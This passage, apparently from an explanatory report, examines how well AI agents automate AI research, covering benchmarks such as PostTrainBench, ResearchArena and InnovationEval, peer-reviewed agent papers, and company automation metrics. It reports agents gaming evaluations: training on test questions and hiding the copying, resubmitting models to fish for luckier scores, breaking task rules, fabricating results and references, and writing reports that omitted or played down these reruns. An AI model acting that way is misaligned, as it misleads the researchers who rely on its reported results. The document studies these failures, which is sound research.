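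Critics replied that AI companies had used such automatic searches for years under the name AutoML. Kahn explains that those systems mostly use random variation or evolutionary algorithms to pick the next change, whereas an agent can read papers and form a hypothesis. Karpathy considered the older methods useless by comparison, because his agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

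### Ten hours to turn a raw model into an assistant

Karpathy's agent started from a working program, but Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents no code in *PostTrainBench*. The paper is about post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

The agent receives an untrained "base" model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a benchmark to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on one high-end chip. It has to find its own data and choose its own method. There are 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing correct commands for other software), creative writing and health advice. The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring or submit a different model.

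In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's programming ability. It first tried to train on 200,000 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours, and lost almost six hours before the training timed out. With four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and got a model that solved 29% of the problems, up from none. A last round raised this to 37%. The agent had made an elementary planning mistake but had time to recover from it.

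The table gives average scores over the whole benchmark, weighted toward the tests where official post-training adds least. The figures for the newer agents come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which also describes a scaffold with the same name.

| Model or agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in March 2026 | 23.2% |
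| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer, with the model GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

The second row shows that a few examples in the prompt, without any training, got most of the way to the best agent's score in March, because base models often give the right answer in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to score about 30% fairly easily by fixing such problems, and thought that going much further would take harder methods. The newer agents have passed 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 66% of the gap between the base models and the official versions, compared with 36% for the best agent in March.

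The comparison with humans is uneven because each side has an advantage. Companies use thousands of chip-hours for official post-training, but they want a model that is good at everything, while the agent can put all its effort into one test. That focus explains how an agent could train Google's Gemma model to 89% on function calling when Google's own version scored 67%. On creative writing, GPT-5.6 Sol's models averaged 26% and the official ones 70%. None of these figures measures what a skilled person would achieve in ten hours on one chip.

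Agents also tended to stay with their first approach. In March, all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and spent their time on new versions of the same script. The TrainExplorer scaffold has its agents choose from methods in more than 300 papers and change one component at a time, so they can tell what caused a gain. TrainExplorer's agents switched strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the coding tool Claude Code, which scored 31.7% with the same underlying model.

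### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has tracked its models on a narrower task. The model receives a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors rather than graphics chips, and has to make it run as fast as possible. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists the average speed-ups. The last column shows how long a ten-hour run would take after each speed-up.

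| Model | Date | Speed-up | Ten hours become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× | 3 h 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | 36 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× | 20 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× | 12 min |

For comparison, Clark writes that a human researcher would probably need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In less than a year, Anthropic's models went from falling short of that speedup to far exceeding it.

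This doesn't mean Mythos Preview did 13 days' work. A fourfold speed-up already removes seven and a half of the ten hours, and Clark doesn't say how much faster a person could make the program in a week. The speed-up also depends on how slow the program was at the start. Code that engineers have already tuned has less room for improvement, as the 11% from Karpathy's loop suggests, so agents are unlikely to make a company's real training runs 52 times faster.

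### Agents against 28 safety researchers

The same kind of loop can search for ways to make models behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used it on ten faults that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, caving in to a user's mistaken belief, and jailbreaks, in which a model obeys a harmful request because somebody has disguised it.

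For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each cycle, an agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing a training method. A second AI system checked the code. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agent began the next cycle in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had already tried.

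On each benchmark, a method was scored by the share of the distance to a perfect result that it had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent couldn't win by perfecting one benchmark and neglecting the rest. A method that closed 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, including on benchmarks they had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

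Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, and the humans closed 20%.

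Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers only submitted written ideas, which the team then implemented and tested. Most of what the agents did was adjust a method after seeing its score and try again, which the researchers could not do. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 had been equally good, random variation alone would have put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The strongest researchers at AI companies may also have had better ideas than the people who took part.

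In another experiment in the same work, the team started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and 30 without one, and both groups ended at about the same level. This suggests that agents may not need a researcher's idea to start from, but people had already turned the problem into benchmarks, and the agents could draw on a literature full of human ideas. For the fault of agreeing with mistaken users, 98% of the agents' methods followed a single approach from that literature. Chen and colleagues found no sign that agents that explored more widely scored better, so sticking to one approach may do little harm when it is a good one.

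The team thinks the result supports dividing the work between people and agents. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods at about $4 an hour, and people, whom the team paid $150 an hour, would refine what the agents find.

### Do agents learn from one problem to the next?

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, measured how much it matters whether an agent can carry experience from one problem to the next, as a human researcher does. Five agents worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity use in different places, with 30 minutes for each problem. In one condition, the agent kept its files and full session history throughout the series. In the other, it started every problem from scratch.

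Memory helped the agents mostly early on. After a quarter of the time, agents with a memory were 24 points ahead of those without on a scale of 0 to 100, mainly because they had a working solution sooner. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Of the five agents, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions on average when it had a memory. The other four finished within a point of their scores without one.

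Memory sometimes made agents perform worse. Qin and colleagues gave fresh agents written lessons from earlier problems, and some very specific lessons led Sonnet to settle on a weaker type of model. As a control, they gave agents lessons from unrelated problems. Relevant lessons gave three of four agents a better first solution than irrelevant ones did, but none of the four finished with a much better solution, and one finished with a worse one.

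Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, and half an hour per problem is short. Still, they tentatively suggest that a company loses little by giving each scored problem to a new agent with no history, which supports dividing up work. Handing over work did much more harm in Liu's relay of game-playing agents, where each agent depended on a short note for rules that nobody had yet worked out. In these comparisons, a new agent could rebuild what it needed by running experiments.

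### Why short pieces suit the loop

Autoresearch passes all five tests for handing over a piece of research. Its most unusual feature is how little each failure matters. Karpathy's agent failed 97% of the time and still improved the program, because a bad change wasted only five minutes and the next experiment started from the last good version. An agent that failed that often would be useless in a chain of pieces that all have to be right. The program and the log of scores also contain most of what a new worker needs to know.

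All of this depends on the score. If it is wrong, the agent will pile up changes that help nobody, and do so quickly.

The first problem is that an agent's score can vary widely between runs. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 41 points across runs. The four best agents in March had overall scores between 20.2% and 23.2%, close enough that their order may have been partly due to chance. Averaging four runs of an experiment halves the noise, but four runs take 20 minutes if each lasts five minutes and four weeks if each lasts a week.

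An agent may also exploit noise in the score by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier result. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in their study, and 26 of those involved such resubmissions. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of the resubmissions reached the top three for its fault.

Overfitting, a problem closely related to noise, occurs when a method improves the test score without improving what the test is meant to measure. An agent learns a little about the particular test each time it sees a score, and after hundreds of scores it may have tuned the method to the test's quirks. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the results did not carry over to other benchmarks. Some of Qin's agents found a robust solution and then replaced it with one that did better on the data they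 could see and worse on the hidden test.

A hidden test helps only with what it covers. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to be caught. The winning methods lowered the ability to follow instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of those drops could be noise, but the overall decline is probably real because all ten results went in the same direction.

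### Cheating, scale and cost

PostTrainBench has the fullest record of reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March, also had the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. It copied test questions into its training data, and in one case renamed functions in a way that hid the copying. Another agent, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the developer's finished model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which scored the 89% on function calling, trained on the test questions in some of its runs on that benchmark. An AI judge looks for such cases and gives those runs the base model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes.

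One violation may have happened because the session was long. After two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's service, but after seven hours and a string of failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context. Starting a fresh session for every cycle, as Chen and colleagues did, puts the rules back in the agent's context each time.

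Even a genuine gain may disappear on a larger model. Suppose the researcher with the sparse-attention project lets an agent tune the width of the window overnight, using models that train for five minutes. Such models have barely learned to use distant text, so the agent may find that a window of 50 tokens doesn't hurt their performance. A large model that had learned to connect the two ends of a long report would perform much worse with that window.

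Evidence is mixed on whether the agents' results carry over to other models. Karpathy's changes still worked when the model's depth was doubled, and Chen's methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an earlier Anthropic study, from April 2026, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model train a stronger one. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that they recovered 97% of a performance gap, against 23% for human researchers. But Clark writes that the result did not carry over to a production model.

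In a later, more successful attempt, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But some of the gain may be overfitting, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising its score on the same kind of audit.

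The last limit is cost. At $2 per chip-hour, Karpathy's 700 experiments would cost about $120. A month on 20,000 chips costs about $29 million, so 700 such runs would cost $20 billion. Karpathy expects companies to limit this cost by having swarms of agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", with people contributing at the edges if they wish. Companies can afford fewer experiments at each larger scale, and somebody still has to decide which small-scale gains go into the largest run.

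## Can agents carry out a whole research project?

In a scored loop, a person has already chosen the question and the measure of success. An agent that runs a whole research project has to choose a hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle it, notice when an approach is failing, and write up a result that other researchers can use. No program can score all of this, so some researchers have sent agents' papers to peer review. Others have asked experts to grade an agent's answer to a question the experts had studied for months, or tested whether an agent can match the gains from a published method it has never seen.

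### A paper that passed peer review

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, goes from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe four stages:

1. The system collects ideas within a field that the user names, plans experiments for each, and searches the literature to discard ideas that are too close to existing papers.
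2. It writes a simple working program, tunes the settings, tests the idea, and then removes parts of the method to see which of them matter. At each step it tries many versions and carries the best one forward.
3. It fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and charts, and searches for papers to cite over 20 rounds.
4. An automated reviewer, also a language model, writes five reviews and combines them into a decision.

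Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) published the same work in the journal *Nature* under the same title.

The team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller and have a lower bar than the main conference, and this one was about ideas that had disappointed in practice. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell below it. The team withdrew the higher-scoring paper, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

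The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. At the workshop's rate, a team that submitted three average papers could expect about two to be accepted. Researchers on the team also reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference.

People also influenced the result. Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and did what the idea required, and that the formatting was correct, but they changed nothing in the papers. They argue that without this selection the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at greater cost, but someone would still have had to find those three. The success rate of one in three applies to papers people had selected, and the rate for everything the system produces is probably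 much lower. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), an independent evaluation found that coding errors caused 42% of The AI Scientist's experiments to fail. Sakana AI has built more than one version, so the figure may not apply to the latest.

Newer models seem to write better papers, judging by the ratings of the system's automated reviewer. Yamada and colleagues report that this reviewer predicts conference decisions about as well as people do. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But the automated reviewer is more lenient. It accepted 52% of the rejected papers and rejected 17% of the accepted ones, while the human reviewers accepted 17% of the papers that another committee had rejected and rejected 52% of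 those it had accepted. Because the automated reviewer accepts so many papers that conferences reject, it is a poor judge of whether weak papers have become good.

Human peer review is noisy as well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says that NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many cheap AI papers and announce only the acceptances. The company Intology reported a paper in the main proceedings of a 2025 conference on language research, a higher level than Sakana AI's success, but people helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers.

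### What the code shows and the paper does not

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) notes that reviewers rarely have time to rebuild the software and run the experiments, even when the code is public. To see what reviewers might miss, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 papers. Their setup, ResearchArena, gave each agent 13 computer science topics, three attempts per topic, and short guidelines on finding an idea, planning experiments and writing them up.

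An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers gave those by Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, an average score of 5.45 out of 10. It gave an average of 5.59 to a sample of papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 to a sample that ICLR had rejected. These similar scores are only weak evidence that Claude Code's papers were as good as human ones, because the reviewer could barely tell good papers from bad. It scored the accepted papers just 0.25 points higher than the rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher.

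The three agents then reviewed all the papers again with access to the code, logs and results. Scores fell for every agent. Two of the researchers also inspected each paper by hand, and the last four rows of the table show their findings.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
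| Results or settings in the paper don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or wrong references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claim | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan or the paper | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Kimi Code sometimes made up results or reported comparisons with methods it had never run. Claude Code did this less often, mostly when an experiment had failed. Codex avoided this partly by attempting less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with Kimi Code's 13, and presented many of its papers as pilot studies.

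Codex did no better with more computing power. When Zhang and colleagues reran eight of the topics with it on eight more powerful chips instead of one, its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They judged that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

Agents produced these papers for about $9 each and with little guidance, so the papers don't show what a well-funded agent could do. The mismatches still matter to anyone who delegates research, because a reader could not have seen most of them from the paper alone.

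### Six days on a question that experts had already answered

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents far more to work with in what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a strong unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders know the subject well enough to judge the answer in detail.

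The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether changes to a language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can control its personality traits separately and in combination. The other is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the old, and the task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly.

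For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional GPU credits, and full internet access. It ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It could hand work to copies of itself and ask several AI reviewers for comments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to work around a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable final draft. The team had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

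The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject). But the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, and one minor result was new to the authors. Earlier research had found that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. The agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect.

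### Five ways the projects went wrong

From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures that kept recurring.

The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. In the personality project, the agent picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that this could be circular. A model trained on text full of cheerful words will use more of them, whether or not anything deeper in its personality has changed.

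The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none made a good alarm, and concluded that no signal of this kind would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap", and the agent's final AI reviewer made the same objection. Over ten rounds of review, the agent had mostly narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of designing a better signal or a stronger test. This was partly because its AI reviewers listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agent gave them similar weight.

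A researcher without a new idea can still recognise a dead end, abandon the work and go back to exploring. The agents rarely did this for more than a single experiment. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small tests with artificial data. With more than 100 hours left, it could have started a fresh copy of itself with no record of the failures, but it spent the rest of the time on a paper about its negative result. The task may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agent no option to report failure.

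The agents made matters worse by using their time and money poorly. The personality agent set aside 42 hours to explore different methods but settled on one after five. It finished with almost two-thirds of its $3,000 unspent, although it could check the balance at any time. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

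Over several days, the agents also lost track of their instructions. Both had been told that the paper could have at most nine pages, but they submitted papers that ran onto a tenth, which NeurIPS would have rejected without reading. Each agent also had one paid credit for the best of the AI review tools, and one agent never used its credit.

These categories overlap, and the collaborators disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity where others see faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

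The failures did not include dishonesty. The copies that did parts of the work misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check them, caught every case. The agents tended to start with exciting claims and drop them when the evidence contradicted them. Claude Code and Kimi Code had a worse record in ResearchArena, perhaps because the model here was stronger or because it was told to check.

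In several of the failures, a researcher could have corrected the agent with a sentence or two. After 14 hours, for example, she could have told the TabPFN agent to retest its rejected signals on data that had really changed over time. Nobody tested whether such advice would have saved the projects. The experiment is evidence against handing an agent a whole project, but it doesn't show how well an agent would do if a person checked in every day.

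### How much can two papers prove?

An agent that succeeded at half of such projects would fail two out of two a quarter of the time. But the scores were well short of success, and the same faults appeared in all five runs, including two pilot runs and one with a different model.

The graders were not neutral, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that he would have left out of a real review. A blind reviewer wouldn't have held that against the agent's paper. Some members of Kirgis's team are also known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves beyond human control, and the team acknowledges that this could have affected how it designed and interpreted the experiment. The team surveyed people with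 other views and released the reviews so that others can judge.

The comparison was also demanding, because the original authors had worked on their papers for months and used far more computing power. But each agent had to answer only one question from the paper, with a budget the authors thought sufficient, and left much of that budget unspent.

### Matching a method the model had never seen

A rediscovery test doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. Epoch AI's InnovationEval asked agents to invent something as good as a recent technique for improving language models after their initial training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports results for one technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours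 of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

An agent's score is the share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method that the agent's own method achieves. For example, if the existing method gets 50 points and SDPO gets 60, an agent whose method gets 53.5 scores 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35% on a generous reading.

But Sol's method also made training much slower. If a method doubles the time per training step, comparing it with another after the same number of steps gives it twice as much computing time. Owen and Bye therefore compared the methods after similar amounts of time and left out the parts of Sol's gain that came from breaking the task's rules. That reduced the figure to 15%, or 51.5 points in the example. Even this small improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

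Both agents nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores, relying on luck as some agents in Chen and colleagues' study had. The InnovationEval logs show that Sol and Fable 5 both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model during training). Its report mentioned the reruns in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the supposedly new methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or that others had invented them.

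Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which reduces the value of delegating it. The shadow evaluations and InnovationEval gave different results on agents' honesty, possibly because agents in InnovationEval had a numerical score they could inflate, while those in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy reviewers who read the whole paper.

### Why knowing the answer was not enough

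While Epoch AI was working on the test, companies released models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models didn't have to invent the method, but they still scored below SDPO's published result.

GPT-6 Astra did best. It rebuilt part of SDPO and developed its method from that. Its report didn't mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 also started building SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model also failed to match the original result.

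They infer that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck, as well as having one. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works, which suggests how this can happen. A good method with one wrong setting can produce the same disappointing numbers as a bad method, and the agent has to decide which it has. One of Owen's interviewees foresaw this problem in 2024, imagining an agent that reported that a method from a paper had failed. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the agents, because researchers usually tune a method before they publish its score.

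The test is harder than it looks because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most research ideas don't work. If ten human teams had each received 3,000 chip-hours and the same instructions, perhaps only one or two would have found something as good. The 15% figure compares the agents with a published success, and without results from such teams we can't tell how far the agents were from a typical researcher. We also can't tell from a single technique how agents would do on others.

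An older test, *MLRC-Bench* (2025), avoids part of this problem by using competitions that people had entered. Agents had to propose and build new methods for seven machine-learning research competitions, and the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between the starting method and the top human entry. The tasks differ too much from InnovationEval's to infer a trend from the 9.3% and 15% scores, but Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

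### Better scaffolds and newer models

Before the shadow evaluations began, eleven of the twelve people surveyed thought that a stronger scaffold would or might fix a failure. To test this, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes in response to single incidents and left the main problems untouched. They also repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a data set that had really changed over time, which the Opus 4.8 agent had used only in its last experiments. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for larger experiments when it finally had a candidate worth testing.

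Two scaffolds are too few to rule out that another would work better. TrainExplorer's agents switched strategy far more often than Claude Code did, and scored higher with the same underlying model. A similar scaffold might stop an agent from settling on an approach after five hours. But TrainExplorer's agents could use a score to check whether a switch had helped, while an agent working on an open question has only its own judgement and that of its AI reviewers.

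There is more reason to expect improvement from the models. The pilot runs, in which Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, produced papers so weak that the team didn't send them to the original authors. Agents have also improved quickly at other long projects, and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, built and released a phone app in a similar scaffold. The models in these tests are no longer the newest, and by December 2026 IO+ was reporting on work done with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5's poor result in InnovationEval may also understate what Anthropic can do internally because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

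Testing newer models requires new questions. GPT-6 Astra had probably read the SDPO paper, so its result on that task is weak evidence of its ability to invent. Every later model will have the same advantage, so Epoch AI will need another technique that is too recent to be in the training data. A shadow evaluation requires researchers who are willing to share an unpublished paper and spend days grading an agent's attempt at it.

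## How much of the AI companies' own research work do AI systems do?

AI companies can observe agents working on questions that nobody outside the company has seen, using employees' code and notes. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published figures on this work, but they measure different things, from lines of code to the outcomes of agents' sessions.

### Who writes the code

AI generated half of the new code at Google, according to a 2026 figure from its parent company, Alphabet, cited by Chan and colleagues. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

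Claude's share of the code depends on what the company counts. Anthropic's leaders have also put it at 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only code merged to production, so it leaves out many of the short programs that researchers write for one experiment and then abandon. It also misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the remaining lines came from other software, not from people.

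A larger problem is that much research produces no code. Suppose the researcher in the sparse-attention project spends two days working out why the scores fell, then widens the window from 500 tokens to 1,000 by changing one number in a settings file. If an agent wrote the other 999 lines of the program, it gets credit for 99.9% of the code.

People can write more code even as AI writes a rising share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what the engineer merged per day in 2024. Anthropic says that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

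### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how automated its research work is as a whole. Mint reports that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic's own models rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (AI is not used) to 5 (AI works autonomously).

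Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on the scale, where AI does most of a task and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, so about two-thirds of all the work was at level 3.

Anthropic placed no work at level 5, which requires the AI to find the problem, solve it autonomously and put the solution into use. An agent that finishes a four-hour assignment alone may still count as level 4 if a person chose the assignment and approved the result. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, describes Anthropic's finding as zero cases of AI completing R&D tasks autonomously, which may therefore be too broad.

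The meaning of 26% depends on how the index weights tasks. Suppose a team has ten tasks, and Claude leads three that would each take a person two hours. If the other seven would each take ten hours, Claude leads 30% of the tasks but only 8% of the hours.

Some of the work that Claude leads might also never have happened without it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If agents add fixes like these equal to a third of a team's own work, AI leads a quarter of the total even though the team does as much as before.

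The records may also favour Claude. An agent logs everything it does, but a researcher who changes her plan on a walk home may leave no record of it. The models that made the ratings could also overrate their own contribution. If these errors were the same in February and August, the rise would be real even if the 26% were too high. People could test this by rating a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

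### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a step towards the automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's published evidence comes from daily use, not a fixed test. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. In eight hours, an agent may do what would have taken a person one hour, or 20.

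OpenAI also estimated how often the agents succeeded, using an AI classifier to examine tasks that researchers had given them between January and July. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain, which could shift the result considerably. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, the reported rate is 57%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 70%.

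Success rates generally rose over those months. But more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so the agents' unaided success rate was less than half their total success rate on those tasks.

This fits OpenAI's definition, because an intern works under direction. It also barely weakens the case for partial automation, since a researcher who interrupts an agent twice for five minutes, on a task that would take her six hours, still saves most of the day. The time she saves depends mainly on how long she has to watch the agent to know when to interrupt, which a count of interventions doesn't include. The finding is a reason against leaving agents alone overnight with a day's work. It also leaves the claim about tasks of "a few days" with less support than the claim about shorter ones, since four to eight hours is at most one working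 day.

In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The company warned that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan*, 2026). For example, if agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 29% of tasks that involve building training environments, increasing monitoring from a tenth of the tasks to half would raise the average from 34% to 54% without any improvement in the agents. The estimates could also understate improvement if researchers give better agents harder work.

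Anthropic reports a much higher success rate, 76% in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks its staff gave Claude Code. But it sorts tasks by how loosely people specify them, not by length, and a Claude model decides whether a session succeeded without corrections. Readers therefore can't tell from the two companies' rates whose agents are better.

### Nearly half of three-hour tasks, or 80% of 15-minute tasks?

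Naam drew a much less impressive number from the chart in OpenAI's September post. The agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80% of tasks that would take roughly 15 minutes. The 80% figure is an average for January to July, and Naam adds that July alone looked similar.

That seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that success rates were rising, but they can both be true if most of the improvement came on longer tasks, because the 80% horizon depends on how agents do on short ones. We can roughly check this by applying the curve METR uses for its time horizons to OpenAI's November figures. The calculation below assumes that all tasks in a group were the same length, 2.8 hours in the first group and 5.7 in the second.

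| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon that these rates imply | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon that these rates imply | 13 min | 16 min |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed. The last row is uncertain because it extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in either group, and rounding in OpenAI's percentages could change each value by several minutes. But the calculation shows how Naam and OpenAI could both be right.

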